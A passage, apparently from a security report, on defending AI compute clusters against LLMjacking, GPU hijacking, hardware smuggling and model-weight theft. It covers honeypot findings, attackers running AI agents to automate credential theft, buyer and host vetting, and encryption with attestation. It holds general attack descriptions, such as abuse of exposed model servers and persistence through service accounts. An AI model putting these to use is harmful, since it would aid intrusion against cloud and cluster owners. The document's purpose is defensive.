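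Symantec's decoy recorded both requests but ran neither. The record therefore shows what the operators wanted done but provides no evidence that the agent ever completed a break-in. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files.

A third study comes closer to documenting a real victim. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* recorded three operators using its decoys to power hacking tools. One pointed an agent at a well-known French auction site and repeatedly told it to retry, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another loaded 150 hacking tools and named no target. Zenity's own summary, *Proof Over Prediction*, says that attackers run such agents "against live third-party targets". That is true of the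 blocked attempt, but it suggests more success than the detailed account supports.

Decoys may also miss more careful criminals. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a network of hijacked machines that targets AI services, automatically rescans promising addresses and keeps a list of decoys to avoid.

### Seizing the processors

Someone who can only send questions to a model is limited to what the model can do, but an exposed model server can also let an intruder run programs on it. The intruder can then replace the model, mine cryptocurrency or look for a way into the rest of the network, and may also copy the model weights. Akamai found that attackers on its decoy used a program that combined a back door with a miner installer. The program could run commands with the rights of whichever account had started Ollama, which is a good reason to run such software under an account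 with few rights.

Google's report of September 2026 describes an intruder who hijacked computing time in a victim's rented cloud. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* gives the fullest account. The intruder got in with a developer's exposed GitHub access token, turned on Google's enterprise AI service, deployed gateway software and opened the firewall so that outsiders could use it. To be able to get back in, the intruder also created a service account with editing rights and exported a key. The intruder then asked the cloud provider to raise the victim's quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several large computing instances at the victim's expense.

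ITmedia doesn't say whether Google granted the extra GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an intruder with an exposed GitHub token started high-performance GPU machines in April, which seems to be the same case. The claim that the intruder started large instances is therefore well supported, but the quota request is evidence only that the intruder wanted more GPUs.

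Google also suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of running open-weight models inside its victims' clouds. This would have kept the group's prompts away from any AI provider that might have noticed them. A criminal gang could want hijacked processors for the same reason, but few gangs are as patient as UNC6508, which had stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

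Both of Google's cases happened in clouds, where someone else owns the chips. Attacks on job schedulers, the software that queues work and assigns it to processors, have older precedents. In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres cut off access after intruders used stolen logins. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that one group was mining cryptocurrency on such machines, in one case only at night to avoid detection. In 2024 the security company Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs over many machines. Ray's job interface accepted work from anyone who could reach it, because its developers expected owners to keep it on a private network.

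Hardware management controllers give an intruder more control than a scheduler does. An intruder who takes over a controller can restart the server from a disk image they choose, so security software installed on the normal operating system never starts. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers use, to its list of exploited flaws. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login. CISA's listing did not connect it with stolen AI computing time, and an ordinary job account is usually easier to get than controller access for a gang that only wants to mine cryptocurrency or resell computing time.

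### AI agents and faster theft of credentials

In another case from the September report, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud and used it to steal thousands of credentials from others in under six hours. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and written instructions, and the resulting agents scanned for targets, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses with little human help. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

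According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the six hours started after the first break-in, so the figure does not cover the whole crime. Google also said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets. Sysdig described a related step in May 2026, when an attacker's AI agent got from one known flaw to an internal database in four moves.

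Google found a second system that sorted, tested and managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. At one minute each, one person would need almost 400 hours to test them by hand.

These accounts show software taking over the repetitive jobs for which a gang would otherwise need more people. RAND's picture of a crime syndicate, with ten experienced professionals working for several months, therefore seems to overstate what this kind of theft requires, since almost any careless victim will do. However, none of the accounts gives the number of people involved, so they don't prove that small groups now do what large ones did before.

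Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that some password-stealing programs now search for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which often contain keys in plain text. A developer's laptop can therefore hold the key to a cluster that connects to the internet only through that laptop.

### Closing the ways in

No model server should have a public address. The operator can restrict it to requests from a private network and put a proxy in front that checks each user's identity. The proxy needs real keys, because an attacker tried the placeholder key from the installation instructions on one of Zenity's decoys, which accepted it. Someone should also scan the operator's addresses from outside every week, since a colleague can expose a server to the internet in a minute. Morin (2026) warns in *LLMjacking* that attackers often test newly exposed services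 within hours.

The management plane needs its own network. Administrators should reach the hardware controllers and the scheduler's administrative accounts only through one guarded machine, with accounts they don't use for email. Then an attacker who compromises an employee's computer through a malicious attachment doesn't also gain access to the controllers. A site with one switch and two administrators can do this with separate virtual networks, but an attacker who takes over the switch can reconnect them.

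Login to that guarded machine should use a passkey or a hardware security key. These resist phishing because the key signs a challenge tied to the real website's address, so a fake site can't use the signed response. They don't protect a session after login. One group that Google tracks ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing a live access token, which let the attackers bypass both the password and the second factor. Sessions should therefore expire quickly, and the system should require the hardware key again before anyone creates an account or raises a quota.

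Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. At the average pace of the Jet Night supplier, a key that expired after an hour would have allowed about 62,500 calls instead of 500,000. It would not have stopped CrowdStrike's intruder, who needed only two minutes. That intruder also used a long-term key to obtain temporary ones, so temporary keys help only if the operator removes the permanent keys that can be used to obtain them.

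Quotas limit how much computing time an intruder can use before a stolen credential expires. On a local cluster, the scheduler can cap the number of GPUs and the weekly GPU-hours for each account. But one of the intruders Google studied kept creating and deleting accounts to get around such limits, so each project should have a cap too, and a second person should approve new accounts and higher quotas. Waiting for approval will annoy researchers with a deadline, so the operator needs someone who can approve requests in the evening.

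Outbound filtering lets servers contact only approved addresses. Most training jobs need only the operator's own storage and perhaps one or two software sources, whereas a miner has to report its work to an outside server and a reseller has to send answers to customers. The approved list has to contain exact names, because an attacker can register a similar one. In one of Google's cases, the attacker registered a web domain that imitated one of the victim's internal machines and routed stolen model access through it. Filtering fails if the intruder can relay traffic through an approved service, but it also protects other people from attacks launched from the cluster.

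Patching matters most for software that outsiders can reach. Zenity saw attackers exploit a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, so a monthly update is too slow for a public gateway. For a small operator, though, securing logins is probably the best first step. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that compromised identities played a part in 83 per cent of the compromises it examined in the second half of 2025. Those compromises affected cloud customers, and the share may differ for local clusters.

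If an intruder gets in, changing one password will not remove the jobs and accounts they created. Ticong advises cancelling sessions and replacing exposed credentials before removing what the intruder set up, because an intruder who still has access can put it back.

### Comparing GPU use with scheduled jobs

Cloud customers can set budget alerts and spending caps, but ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that these work only if somebody has switched them on. Customers who haven't will still get an invoice eventually. The owner of a local cluster has already paid for the chips, so a stolen GPU-hour adds only a little to the electricity bill.

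The operator can replace the missing invoice with a comparison:

unexplained GPU-hours = GPU-hours in use − GPU-hours assigned to scheduled jobs

Suppose a cluster has four DGX B300 servers with 32 GPUs. The scheduler's log shows the assigned hours, and the GPUs' own counters show the hours in use. These figures are invented for one day:

| Time | Assigned | In use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
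| 08:00 to 16:00 | 200 | 160 | −40 |
| 16:00 to 24:00 | 96 | 80 | −16 |
| 00:00 to 08:00 | 24 | 80 | +56 |
| Whole day | 320 | 320 | 0 |

The daily total looks normal because people reserve GPUs during the day and leave some idle while they fix their code, which offsets the unscheduled work at night. The 56 unexplained GPU-hours equal seven GPUs running for eight hours. An operator should therefore compare the figures at least hourly, and preferably for each GPU, so that idle time on one GPU doesn't mask unauthorised use of another.

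Power gives a second measurement. Assume that an idle server draws 4 kilowatts and a fully busy one 14, so that each busy GPU adds 1.25 kilowatts. At night the scheduler has assigned three GPUs on average, and the cluster should draw

4 × 4 + 3 × 1.25 = 19.75 kilowatts

If the meter shows 28.5 kilowatts, the extra 8.75 kilowatts again point to seven GPUs. Over the night they use 70 kilowatt-hours, which cost $10.50 at an assumed 15 cents each, too little for the accounts department to question. Renting the same GPU-hours would cost about $403 at November's American price of $7.19 per GPU-hour.

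The power estimate is rougher, because a GPU's power draw depends on the job and the fans work harder on a hot day, so one hijacked GPU could go unnoticed. But an intruder with administrator rights can falsify the GPU counters and perhaps the reading from the server's management controller. The operator should therefore take the power figure from a meter in the rack's power strip that has its own login, and investigate whenever the two methods disagree.

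An intruder who uses a valid job account escapes both checks, because the GPUs are working on a job the scheduler assigned and the power rises by the expected amount. The same is true of a corrupt employee or a customer who has lied about who they are. A model server that runs all day has a similar weakness, since its GPUs are always assigned and unauthorised requests look like ordinary demand. The operator of such a server has to compare the number of requests per key with what each user normally sends.

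For job accounts, the operator has to check that the right person wanted the job. Ticong recommends tracing unusual GPU use to an approved project and user. A small operator can email each user every morning with a list of the jobs that ran under their name and what the time would have cost to rent. A researcher will probably notice a $403 job that ran at 3 a.m. while they were asleep. The email should go to an address that can't be changed from the cluster account, and the project leader should get a weekly copy in case the researcher ignores the daily emails.

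A patient thief can still take a little computing time each night from someone who runs hundreds of jobs. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that attackers who keep their use low may go unseen. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that companies are only beginning to learn how much AI they normally use, which makes this a good time to break in unnoticed. A new cluster has no normal pattern of use for its first few weeks. During that time the operator could require a hardware key for every job above a set size, so that a thief with only a stolen password or session can't start one.

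## Buyers, renters and second-hand hardware

A criminal group can get access to servers through a valid contract instead of a stolen login. It can buy them through a front company, rent them under a false identity, or get retired machines from a broker who doesn't check buyers. The seller or host may not find out for months, if ever, that the customer is a criminal group.

The best evidence of how such frauds work comes from prosecutions of people accused of smuggling AI chips to China. These cases concern export law, and none involves a gang building a cluster for its own crimes. But a gang's front company would face the same checks as a smuggler's, so anyone who sells or rents out AI hardware can learn from how smugglers get past those checks.

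### How smugglers got past the paperwork

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners used it to buy NVIDIA GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments totalling 400 A100 GPUs allegedly got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, containing ten supercomputers and 50 H200 GPUs. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, counts 50 H200s among the chips that reached China, but they probably never arrived, because the government is seeking to confiscate 50 H200s.

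A seller who looked Janford up would have found a real company, but its line of business and its address in a Tampa office building should have raised questions. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* describes the address as phony. One of the accused tried to rename the firm "Janford AI Solutions Realty", which would probably not have reassured a careful seller. However, one seller was allegedly part of the scheme. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that prosecutors describe Brian Raymond, one of the four people charged, as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell NVIDIA GPUs.

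Insiders also feature in the case of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, where the dummy machines came after a lot of paperwork. Two of the three accused worked for Supermicro, one as a board member and senior vice-president and the other as a general manager in Taiwan, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allegedly told a company in Southeast Asia what to order, then helped to prepare false records naming it as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the sales. The company had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Scannell reports that Supermicro put both men on leave and said they had broken its policies and compliance controls.

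Accurate shipping papers can also mislead if the goods are later sent on to another country. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, of smuggling more than $300 million in hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

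In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of B300 servers. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. According to a prosecutors' document cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), company staff must visit any client who buys more than eight high-end servers. One route, through Japan and Hong Kong, carried exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, but a seller who sets a threshold should expect orders just below it, and should add up the orders of related companies. Prosecutors called an NVIDIA manager the "key figure" because he had authorised the release of the chips.

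Most of these accusations have not yet led to convictions:

| Case | Guilty pleas | Charges not yet proved |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | None reported | All charges against four people |
| Supermicro servers | Ting-Wei Sun, a broker | Charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a fugitive |
| Hao Global, Houston | The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu | Charges against two other men |
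| Earthmade | None reported | Three counts against Greg Lui |
| B300 servers from Taiwan | None reported | All charges against nine people |

The Houston case is the best established. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the Justice Department says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs (Axios, *DOJ*, 2025). Investigators seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash (Justice Department, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). In June 2026 a California court sentenced another man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

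Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not settle the guilt of Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved the trial to March 2027, but that article survives as a repost on a web forum and is weak evidence.

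Investigators discovered all of these schemes, so the cases may overrepresent the clumsy ones.

### Checking a buyer

A seller can make the following checks, roughly in this order. The last two columns are judgements, drawn partly from the cases above:

| Check | What to obtain | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | The official register entry, and a call to a number found independently | Invented companies, impostors | A properly registered front |
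| Beneficial owner | Identity documents of the people who own or control the company | Owners under sanctions or with known convictions | A relative or paid stand-in |
| Source of funds | Recent accounts, and payment from the buyer's own bank account | Money from unexplained third parties | Money that passes through the buyer's account first |
| Delivery site | A lease or data-centre contract, and a visit | Mailboxes and freight depots | A real site that the machines soon leave |
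| Power and cooling | The data centre's own confirmation of the kilowatts reserved | Sites that couldn't run the order | Capacity hired for show |
| Intended use | The models, the number of users, the staff who will run them | Businesses with no need for the hardware | A well-rehearsed story |
| Later re-checks | Serial numbers read from running machines, current ownership | Moves, sales and takeovers | Whatever happens between checks |

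The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. In the US, a seller has to rely on asking the customer who that is, because American companies have not had to report their owners to the Treasury since March 2025, and sellers could not search those reports even before then. Knowing the owners' names may not help much. Prosecutors have named Janford's two owners, but the names would have alerted a seller only if the owners already had a record of wrongdoing. Screening by nationality would be unfair and would also miss people. Two of the four people charged in the Janford case, including the supplier, are US citizens.

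Payments are harder to fake than a business plan, because a bank keeps the record. Prosecutors say that the Janford group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. A shipping company has no obvious reason to buy servers on that scale. A manufacturer selling to Earthmade might have seen only the payments from Earthmade, but Earthmade's bank was better placed to notice where the money came from. For a large order, the seller should therefore ask how the buyer is funding it and see a bank statement, or deal with a lender who has already checked.

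The site and its electricity belong together. The power an order needs is

power needed = number of servers × power per server × allowance for cooling

Eight DGX B300 servers at 14 kilowatts each need about 146 kilowatts, assuming another 30 per cent for cooling. An ordinary American office circuit can continuously supply a little under 2 kilowatts, so even one of these servers would need eight circuits. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department published warning signs for chip sellers, including a data centre's inability to show that it had enough power, cooling and space. The seller should confirm the capacity with the data centre directly, because a buyer can use one genuine letter about 500 kilowatts to support separate orders with three manufacturers.

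Estimating the buyer's electricity needs would have been revealing in the Supermicro case. An FBI official mentioned hundreds of diverted servers, but $2.5 billion spread over even 999 servers is $2.5 million each, several times the price of an eight-GPU machine. The Justice Department also describes thousands of dummies, which fits the total better. If the company bought 5,000 servers at $500,000 each, and each drew 10 kilowatts, it needed 50 megawatts before cooling. Few companies have that much electricity available, and those that do have a substation they can show a visitor. Anyone who saw the boxes in a warehouse should have asked when the buyer planned to plug the servers in.

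A written statement of intended use is weak evidence, since any chatbot can produce a plausible one in a minute. A call between engineers is better, because someone who really plans to run a cluster will have opinions about the scheduler and the network cables, and will probably ask awkward questions about delivery dates. The check still has to start with whether the order makes sense for the buyer. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in the Janford case, called a property company sending GPUs to Asia "a round peg in a square hole".

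Seven checks also give less protection than they seem to. If six checks before the sale each caught half of all frauds, independently of the others, fewer than 2 per cent of frauds would pass all six. But one false data-centre contract could satisfy the site, power and use checks together. If those three count as one, only four checks are independent, and about 6 per cent of frauds would pass. A seller gains more from one piece of evidence that the customer didn't supply, such as the findings of an unannounced visit, than from more of the customer's own documents.

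Operators should re-check customers on a schedule and whenever there is a new owner, a new bank account, a change of name or a request to move the machines. The contract has to allow these re-checks from the start, including visits and remote checks of the machines' location, because a customer who already has the servers has no reason to agree later. The scheduled re-checks could come after one month and again after six, since a smuggler wants the machines out of the building quickly.

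The person who approves the sale should not earn commission on it or report to somebody who does. The Supermicro and Taiwan cases both involve allegations against people on the selling side who helped to approve orders. A three-person reseller can ask its accountant or a lawyer to approve any sale above a set value. These checks take time and money, and they are hardest on honest start-ups with no trading history. A seller can deliver to these start-ups in stages, sending the second batch only after seeing the first one running.

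### Identity checks for renters

A renter never takes delivery of the hardware, so the checks on site and power don't apply. Rentals also involve smaller sums, and a host that charges $1,380 a day for an eight-GPU server can't spend a week investigating someone who wants it for an afternoon. The host can give new customers a low limit and require a payment card in their own name, then ask for company documents and a video call when they want more GPUs or a longer contract. A gang can get around the limit by opening ten small accounts, so the host should also look for accounts that share cards, phone numbers or devices. These checks don't stop a criminal who uses an account stolen from an honest customer.

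In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory for companies that rent out raw computing power, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that a provider would have to set up a customer identification programme, verify its foreign customers' identities, make sure its foreign resellers did the same, and report certain work on large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. It would also have to check foreign customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Providers would have had a year to comply after the rule became final (Mondaq, 2024).

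The proposed rule does not seem to have become final. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. That entry relies on a copy from March 2025, so a provider should check the official register before assuming that it has no duty under the rule. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one signed by President Trump in 2021 about foreign hackers and one by President Biden in 2023 about AI (National Law Review, 2024). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which leaves the reports on AI training with less legal support than the identity checks.

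Even if finalised, a rule of this kind would do little about a domestic gang, because the duty to verify applies only to foreign customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't fill this gap either.

India has gone further, and since 2022 its national cybersecurity agency has required data centres and cloud providers to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their purpose in renting, and to keep these records for at least five years. These requirements are close to the list of checks for buyers. China requires users of many network services to register under their real names. The EU has a narrower rule that requires companies that register web addresses to verify their customers' identities, but it doesn't cover someone who only rents a server. Where the law doesn't require such checks, hosts that make them may lose customers to hosts that don't, and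 criminals will prefer hosts that don't check.

### Hosts that serve criminals

Some hosts knowingly rent to criminals. The trade calls this bulletproof hosting, because the host ignores complaints and keeps its customers online. Complicity is hard to prove, since a merely negligent host can look the same from outside.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial-crime agency arrested two men who ran the hosting companies WorkTitans and MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers. Investigators suspect them of making resources available to people under EU sanctions. A year earlier the EU had sanctioned PQHosting and the two brothers behind it for helping Russia's campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. News of the sanctions leaked nearly two weeks early, and in that time the network's assets moved to a new brand under WorkTitans. One of the arrested men, Andrey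 Nesterenko, denies that the move was an attempt to evade sanctions. He says the hardware and customers had already moved, and that he did not know of any misuse.

KrebsOnSecurity mentions no AI hardware among the servers, and the alleged users were pro-Russian hackers rather than a gang after money. The case still shows how screening can fail. A supplier who checked WorkTitans against the sanctions list after the transfer would have found nothing, because the list named the previous company. The supplier would have learned more by asking who had owned the servers a month earlier and who connected them to the internet. WorkTitans reached the wider internet only through MIRhosting, which Nesterenko also ran.

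A gang could probably buy a small hosting company the way cargo thieves buy carriers, though none of the cases above shows this happening with AI clusters. An operator that rents space or sells servers to hosting companies should still repeat its checks when one of them changes owner.

Honest customers can suffer when police raid a data centre they share with criminals. After the Dutch raid, the new brand's customers received a message that the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered. An operator with machines in someone else's data centre should keep a backup in another company's building. It should also store its invoices and serial numbers outside the data centre, so that it can prove to the police which machines it owns.

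### What a host should monitor

Without opening a customer's files, a host can measure how much power the machines draw, how busy the GPUs are, how much data leaves and where it goes. Some abuse is visible in these measurements. A server that tries to connect to thousands of addresses in an hour is probably scanning for victims, and one that keeps connecting to a cryptocurrency-mining service is probably mining. Fraud is much harder to spot, because a model writing scam messages uses the machine in the same way as a model answering customers' emails.

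The host would have to read the prompts and answers to tell those two apart. Its other customers, who may include a clinic, a law firm or a company with a secret product, have good reasons to object. Staff with that access would also become targets for bribery. Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host's administrators, protects these customers and criminal tenants equally well. A host that offers it therefore relies more on checking customers' identities at sign-up and monitoring outgoing traffic.

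Automatic alarms would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose that 10 of a host's 1,000 customers are criminals, and that its software flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 8 criminals and about 50 honest customers, so roughly six out of seven alarms will be false. Criminals may be rarer than this, in which case an even larger share of the alarms would be false. It is therefore better for the host to phone a flagged customer than to cut off a server that might belong to a hospital.

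A sensible compromise is for hosts to record power, GPU use and network traffic for every customer, keep the records for a fixed period such as 90 days, and say so in the contract. A host would look at content only after a specific complaint or a court order, with two people approving the access and a log of what they opened. This is consistent with EU law, under which governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, but a host that learns of illegal material and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Some fraud will go unnoticed. That seems acceptable for a single server writing messages, since the alternative is to read every customer's content, but a host can reasonably ask a customer who wants hundreds of GPUs to explain more.

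The host should add a separate clause requiring tenants who sublet to keep identity records for their own customers and to produce them within a day of an abuse complaint.

### Leases, credit and insolvency

A front company can get a server without paying full price. In a long-firm fraud, the criminals place small orders and pay on time until the supplier trusts them, then take a large order on credit and disappear. They can also lease a server and disappear with it. A $550,000 server on a three-year lease costs about $15,000 a month before interest. A group that vanished after three payments would have spent about $46,000, roughly $500,000 less than the purchase price, on a machine that traders have advertised in China for $3 million.

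Lessors of cars and excavators already face this fraud, and they protect themselves with deposits, personal guarantees and insurance. A lease for AI servers should also name the exact address where they will be kept, give the lessor a right to inspect, and require a monthly reading of serial numbers from the running machines. The lessor should register its interest in the equipment where the law allows, so that an honest buyer who searches can find that somebody else owns it. Inspections matter more than the deposit, because a deposit of 20 per cent, or $110,000, would still leave the fraud very profitable at the Chinese price.

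An honest operator can lose control of its machines if it becomes insolvent. Technicians leave when their wages stop, and the liquidator has to raise money quickly and may not know what is on the drives. The operator's hall may also contain customers' servers, which a hurried auctioneer could easily sell by mistake. Each hosting contract should name the customer, list the serial numbers of its servers, and give it the right to collect them within a few days. An operator can prepare for its own failure by giving its lawyer instructions for wiping the machines and telling the lawyer who holds the keys. A liquidator is more likely to follow a two-page procedure than to work one out.

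### Repairs, resale and disposal

A machine that leaves for good should leave without data, working credentials or any doubt about who has it. The usual reference for removing data is SP 800-88, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines three methods:

| Method | What it involves | What it resists | When a cluster operator would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
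| Clear | Overwriting or resetting through normal commands | Ordinary recovery software | Reuse inside the organisation |
| Purge | Erasing with the drive's own sanitise command, or destroying its encryption key | Laboratory recovery | Sale, or return to a lessor |
| Destroy | Shredding, melting or similar | Laboratory recovery, and any reuse | Failed drives, or very sensitive data |

Overwriting is often not enough for solid-state drives, which keep spare storage that normal commands can't reach. Self-encrypting drives offer a quick alternative, because replacing the encryption key makes the old data unreadable within seconds. This works only if the drive encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the old key survives. After either method, and before the disposal firm collects the machine, somebody should read back a sample of the drive and record its serial number, the method, the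 date and their own name.

A failed drive may not accept an erase command, but a workshop could still read its data. Operators should therefore buy a support contract that lets them keep failed drives, and should shred those drives. A GPU tray sent for repair poses less risk because its main memory loses its data when the power goes off.

Passwords can survive a perfect disk wipe because the management controller stores its own accounts and network settings, and switches keep theirs in configuration files. The operator should reset both to factory settings, remove the machine from any online management account, and revoke every key and certificate it held. Deleting a key from the server is not enough, because a copy on an old backup may still give access to the rest of the cluster. If several controllers share an administrator password, retiring one is a good time to change it on the others.

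NVIDIA can't be relied on to vet the buyer. Maruccia reports that a company spokesman said its controls track all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older chips. But Patel writes that the company has repeatedly said it can't see where hardware goes once it has left authorised channels, a claim that fits the smuggling cases better.

A seller of used servers should apply the same checks as for new ones, scaled to the price. Brokers need particular attention because they can truthfully say they won't use the machines. The seller can ask a broker to name the final customer, or at least to keep records of the resale and show them on request. A broker who refuses to have serial numbers on the invoice, doesn't want to test the machines, or offers well above the market price is a bad risk. Selling instead to a refurbisher that the manufacturer recommends will usually bring in less money.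 With A100 servers tripling in price in China, the difference may be large, which will matter to a small operator short of cash.

Operators who buy second-hand risk buying stolen hardware, which in many countries they would have no right to keep, even if they bought it in good faith. The buyer should ask for the chain of invoices back to the first owner, compare the serial numbers on the papers with those read from the running GPUs, and hold back part of the price until they match. A used server may also arrive with the previous owner's data or altered controller software, so the new owner should wipe the drives and reinstall the manufacturer's software before connecting it to anything.

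## Protecting the model weights stored on a cluster

Wiping drives protects the weights only on machines that the operator chooses to give up. Weights on a working server also need protection, because a theft can go unnoticed and nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND points out that a thief needs only two things to use the copy: enough hardware for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its numbers fit together. One server can be enough, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Thiergart warns that thieves can also remove the model's safety training.

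### Which weights need secrecy

An operator that runs a published model unchanged has no weights to keep secret, but it should still check that nobody has tampered with its copy. It can do this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, with the one the developer published.

Some operators run a developer's closed model on their own premises under licence. Theft of the weights would hurt the developer more than the operator, so the licence is likely to include security conditions.

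The most common secret on a local cluster is probably a public model that the operator has trained further on its own records. Many operators train only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how the public model behaves. Anyone can download the public model, so only the adapter is secret. It may take up only 1 GB, compared with 500 GB for the model.

The operator has to find every copy of the weights before encrypting anything. Training programs save the weights at intervals, backup software copies those files, and researchers take some home. In 2025 Thiergart said that even leading AI companies sometimes still had weights on researchers' laptops. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack vector. From SL2 upwards, it calls for operators to keep weights only on servers, and either to block unauthorised copying or to search the network regularly for unauthorised copies.

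### Encryption and custody of the keys

RAND asks for encryption of at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits at SL2. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine trying a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A thief will therefore look for the key instead, so where the operator keeps it matters most.

Operators usually encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key. The encrypted data key can be stored on the same drive as the weights, because nobody can use it without the master key. The master key stays on a separate key server, ideally inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

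Encrypting the weight files separately adds protection that the DGX B300's self-encrypting drives do not provide. Once the server has started and unlocked the drives, any program with permission to open the files can read their contents. If the weight files are also encrypted separately, an intruder on a running server still needs the data key or has to wait until a program loads the model.

The key server should be in another building, or at least in another locked room. Small sites often undo this separation for convenience, by leaving a USB stick with the key in the server so that it can restart after a power cut, or by writing the password into a start-up script. Another shortcut is to store the key in a security chip on the server's circuit board, which unlocks the drives whenever the unmodified server starts. This protects the data if a thief takes only the drives, but gives much less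 protection if the thief takes the whole machine.

The operator also needs a way to recover the master key if the key server is destroyed. It can split a backup into three parts, any two of which restore the key, and leave one each with a director, a lawyer and a bank, so that no holder can restore the key alone. If two of the parts go missing and the key server fails, the model is lost for good, so the operator should test the recovery once a year. A second key server at another site would let the cluster restart if the first is unavailable.

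### From storage to shutdown

While a model is in storage, its weights are encrypted and the server storing them has no usable key. Before the key server releases one, it has to check what software the cluster is running, because an intruder could have installed a program that copies the weights as soon as the key arrives. It checks this through remote attestation, in which a machine sends cryptographic proof of its hardware and the software it is running.

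*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on the Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B300. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer, and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's ordinary operating system never has. The processor also calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and produce their own signed report. Once a verifier has accepted both, the GPUs release temporary session keys to encrypt data passing between the chips. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the virtual machine and the NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure.

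The key that decrypts the weights is separate from these session keys. The operator's key server checks the virtual machine's software fingerprint against a list of approved software. If the fingerprint is on the list, the key server sends the key, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over encrypted links. When the server running the virtual machine shuts down, its memory loses the decrypted weights and only the encrypted files remain. The virtual machine must pass attestation again at the next start to get the key.

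This technique, called confidential computing, protects an operator that owns its machines against misuse of its own administrator accounts. A corrupt technician or an intruder with a stolen administrator password can no longer simply read the weights from memory.

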